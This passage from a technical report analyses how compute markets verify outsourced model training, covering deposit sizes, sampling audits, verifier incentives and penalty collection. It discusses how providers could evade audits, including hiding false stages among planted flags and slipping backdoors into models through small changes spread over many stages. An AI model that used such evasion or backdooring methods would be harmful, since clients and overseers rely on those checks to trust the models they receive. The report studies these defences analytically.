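Su and colleagues also calculate deposits for their million-iteration run, which the table shows for intervals of 2,000 iterations. The last two columns give the lowest fee at which an honest provider breaks even, and that fee plus the cost of the committee. Both use the paper's payoff formula with a false rejection rate of 0.5 per cent and a training cost of $24.34.

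| Share audited | Committee cost | Deposit | Lowest fee | Fee plus committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.24 | $2,435.68 | $36.70 | $37.94 |
| 5% | $6.20 | $493.09 | $26.94 | $33.14 |
| 10% | $12.40 | $255.84 | $25.75 | $38.15 |
| 15% | $18.60 | $180.90 | $25.37 | $43.97 |

A smaller audit needs a larger deposit, and the client ends up paying for part of it. At 1 per cent audited, an honest provider expects to lose about $12 of its deposit per job through false rejections, half the cost of the training, and has to charge for that. Of the four options, the 5 per cent audit is the cheapest for the client. Su and colleagues recommend 5 or 10 per cent. (The comparison keeps the false rejection rate fixed, although it would rise with the number of checks.)

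Each deposit equals $24.34 divided by the audited share, plus the committee's cost, and does not come from the full inequality. This calculation is close to a rule that *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) gives as the standard test for services that answer queries with a language model. Under that rule, honesty pays if the probability of an audit times the money at stake is at least what the provider saves by cheating. The rule leaves out false rejections, the lost fee and any outside gain.

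The $24.34 is probably the cost of the whole training run, since the other figures imply about 33 hours on a GPU that rents for roughly 70 cents an hour. But dividing by the audited share makes sense only if the provider fakes a single interval, and faking one interval out of 500 saves about five cents, not $24. These deposits are therefore much larger than they need to be to deter providers from skipping work.

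These deposits are far too small to deter tampering. With a fee of $30 and 5 per cent of iterations audited, a deposit of $493 is enough only if the outside gain from tampering is below about $25. A backdoor in a model that a company relies on could be worth much more than that.

The payoff formula also leaves out the cost of tying up a large deposit. By the same rule, a training run that costs $1 million needs a deposit of about $100 million if the committee audits 1 per cent of it. At 5 per cent annual interest, holding that sum for three months costs $1.25 million, more than the training. Auditing 10 per cent would cut the interest to about $125,000.

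### Doing without a deposit

If the provider cares only about money, a client may need no deposit and very few checks. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zishuo Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a scheme as incentive-secure if honest training earns strictly more than any amount of cheating. A scheme can meet this definition even if some cheating goes undetected.

Suppose a job pays $200 and costs $100 to train, and a verifier replays one randomly chosen stage. A provider that trains half the stages honestly passes half the time, so it expects $100 in fees. It spends $50 on training, so its expected profit is $50, compared with $100 for an honest provider. A provider that trains a share ρ of the stages expects ρ times the honest profit, so training every stage is most profitable. If the verifier replays more than one stage, a provider's chance of passing falls faster than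 its costs as it skips more stages.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues prove results for a harder setting, in which several providers race to finish a job on a blockchain. Skipping work then also improves a provider's chance of winning. Let T be the number of stages, β the cost of training as a share of the reward, and κ the probability that a false stage fails when a verifier checks it. The constant λ limits how quickly a provider's chance of winning falls as it does more honest work. If the reward is high enough for honest providers to make a profit, and a little higher when there are few checks, honesty pays without any penalty when the number of checks is at least the larger of

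2(λ + β)/(βκ) and 2 ln(T/β)/κ

With 1,000 stages, a reward of twice the cost, no race and κ = 1, this gives 16 checks. With 10,000 stages, it gives 20. These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary, since one check was enough in the simple example.

If a provider who gets caught also pays a penalty of γ times the reward, the number of checks only has to exceed the larger of β/(γκ) and λ/κ. The length of the run no longer matters. In the same example, with a penalty equal to the reward, one check is enough.

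The tests used two small image networks with 1,000 stages each, a reward of twice the cost and no penalty. Without a race, honest training was the most profitable choice even when each verifier checked only one stage. With ten or more checks, a provider lost money unless it trained at least 90 per cent of the stages honestly. Checking 50 stages took a verifier 6.1 per cent of the training time, so the five verifiers together added about 31 per cent.

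The theorems assume that an honest run always passes. The provider and verifiers use the same random seeds and therefore the same batches, but their GPUs may still round differently. Zhao, Chen and colleagues suggest using high precision and a very small tolerance. They ran their experiments on one computer, so the results don't show how often honest providers would fail on other machines.

### Paying the people who check

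The better an audit deters cheating, the less reason verifiers have to carry it out. If no provider cheats, every stage a verifier replays will be correct, so the verifier could save effort by reporting "passed" without checking. But once verifiers stop checking, providers can cheat again. Zhao, Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme can make honesty the best choice for both sides if checking costs something and verifiers report only "passed" or "failed".

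Paying checkers only for catching cheating gives them little reason to check when operators are honest. In *EigenAI* (2026), a design for verifying a language model's answers, challengers and verifiers share the money that a dishonest operator forfeits. They would earn nothing from honest operators, so the design also allows small bounties for random audits, funded by user fees. *TAO* also funds random audits through user fees, and it pays committee members a fixed amount whatever they decide. Fixed pay gives members no motive to favour one side, but members who skip the work receive it too.

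Zhao, Chen and colleagues instead have the provider plant flags for verifiers to find. The provider trains a fifth of the stages with one of two alternative random seeds and commits to a secret list of these flagged stages. They are still valid training, but with differently chosen batches. A verifier earns a reward for each flag it identifies correctly and loses twice that amount for a wrong report. The scheme uses two alternative seeds so that a verifier who sees that the normal seed doesn't fit still has to rerun the stage to find out which seed does.

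The reward for a flag must be more than 11 times the cost of training one stage. For each stage it checks, a verifier then earns at least 2.2 times that cost on average and spends about 1.2 times that cost. If five verifiers each check 50 stages of a 1,000-stage run, their pay totals 55 per cent of the training cost.

Flags also let the provider hide false stages. It can list a false stage as a flag, and a verifier who tries one of the two alternative seeds and finds that it doesn't fit will assume the other does. The false stage then passes about half the time. *SEDULity*, which builds on this scheme, also puts the chance of catching a checked false stage at 50% with flags and 100% without them.

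OVIG has no such device. Su and colleagues assume that all participants maximise their profit and that most committee members replay the intervals honestly. But a member who wants only profit would rather vote to accept without replaying anything, unless someone checks the members' work.

### Collecting the penalty

A fine works only if the provider can pay it. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes a scheme in which the client checks that several workers can each afford a fine, gives them all the same job, and fines those whose answers are wrong. In *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022), workers pay a deposit before they start, so nobody has to collect the money from them afterwards.

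Someone impartial must still decide who loses a deposit, and VeriML has nobody in that role. *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market* (2020) describes a market in which both sides pay a deposit and a mediator settles disputes by running the job several times. If those runs give different results, the mediator concludes that the client submitted a job that doesn't always produce the same result, and the client loses its deposit.

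That rule would be harsh on anyone who orders ordinary GPU training, where rounding alone can change the result. The deposits must also cover all the mediator's runs, so for a training job they would be several times its price. A referee who narrows the dispute to one operation, as in Verde, needs far less.

### Providers who want something else

VeriML assumes that providers cheat only for money, which will not always be true. The payoff inequality can include other motives as an outside gain V, but the client then has to guess what a false model is worth to the provider. If the guess is too low, the deposit will be too small.

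*TAO* lists cheap cheating, such as running a smaller model, and targeted cheating, such as planting small disturbances in the computation, as separate strategies with separate costs. It aims to set penalties so that honest work is more profitable than cheap cheating. This is possible because the provider can't save more than the job costs, but there is no similar limit on what someone might gain from a wrong answer or a backdoor.

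Zhao, Chen and colleagues consider such providers in an appendix. With flags, 1,000 stages and 50 checks by one verifier, a provider who needs only ten false stages has about a 78 per cent chance of passing. That chance falls below 5 per cent only when about 120 stages are false. The researchers therefore want to limit the harm each false stage can do. The provider would publish a compressed version of its states, which verifiers could use to estimate how far the weights moved in each stage and find unusually large changes. The researchers leave the details to future work. A provider who makes small changes over many stages would look normal, as with the suspicion scores described earlier.

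Penalties may also fall on the wrong party, because the provider pays the deposit but the person who tampers with the model may be one of its employees. Zhao, Chen and colleagues point to an intern who allegedly sabotaged language-model training at ByteDance. The company reportedly sought $1.1 million in damages from the intern. Such an employee loses nothing when the provider forfeits its deposit, although the risk of losing it gives the provider a reason to watch its staff.
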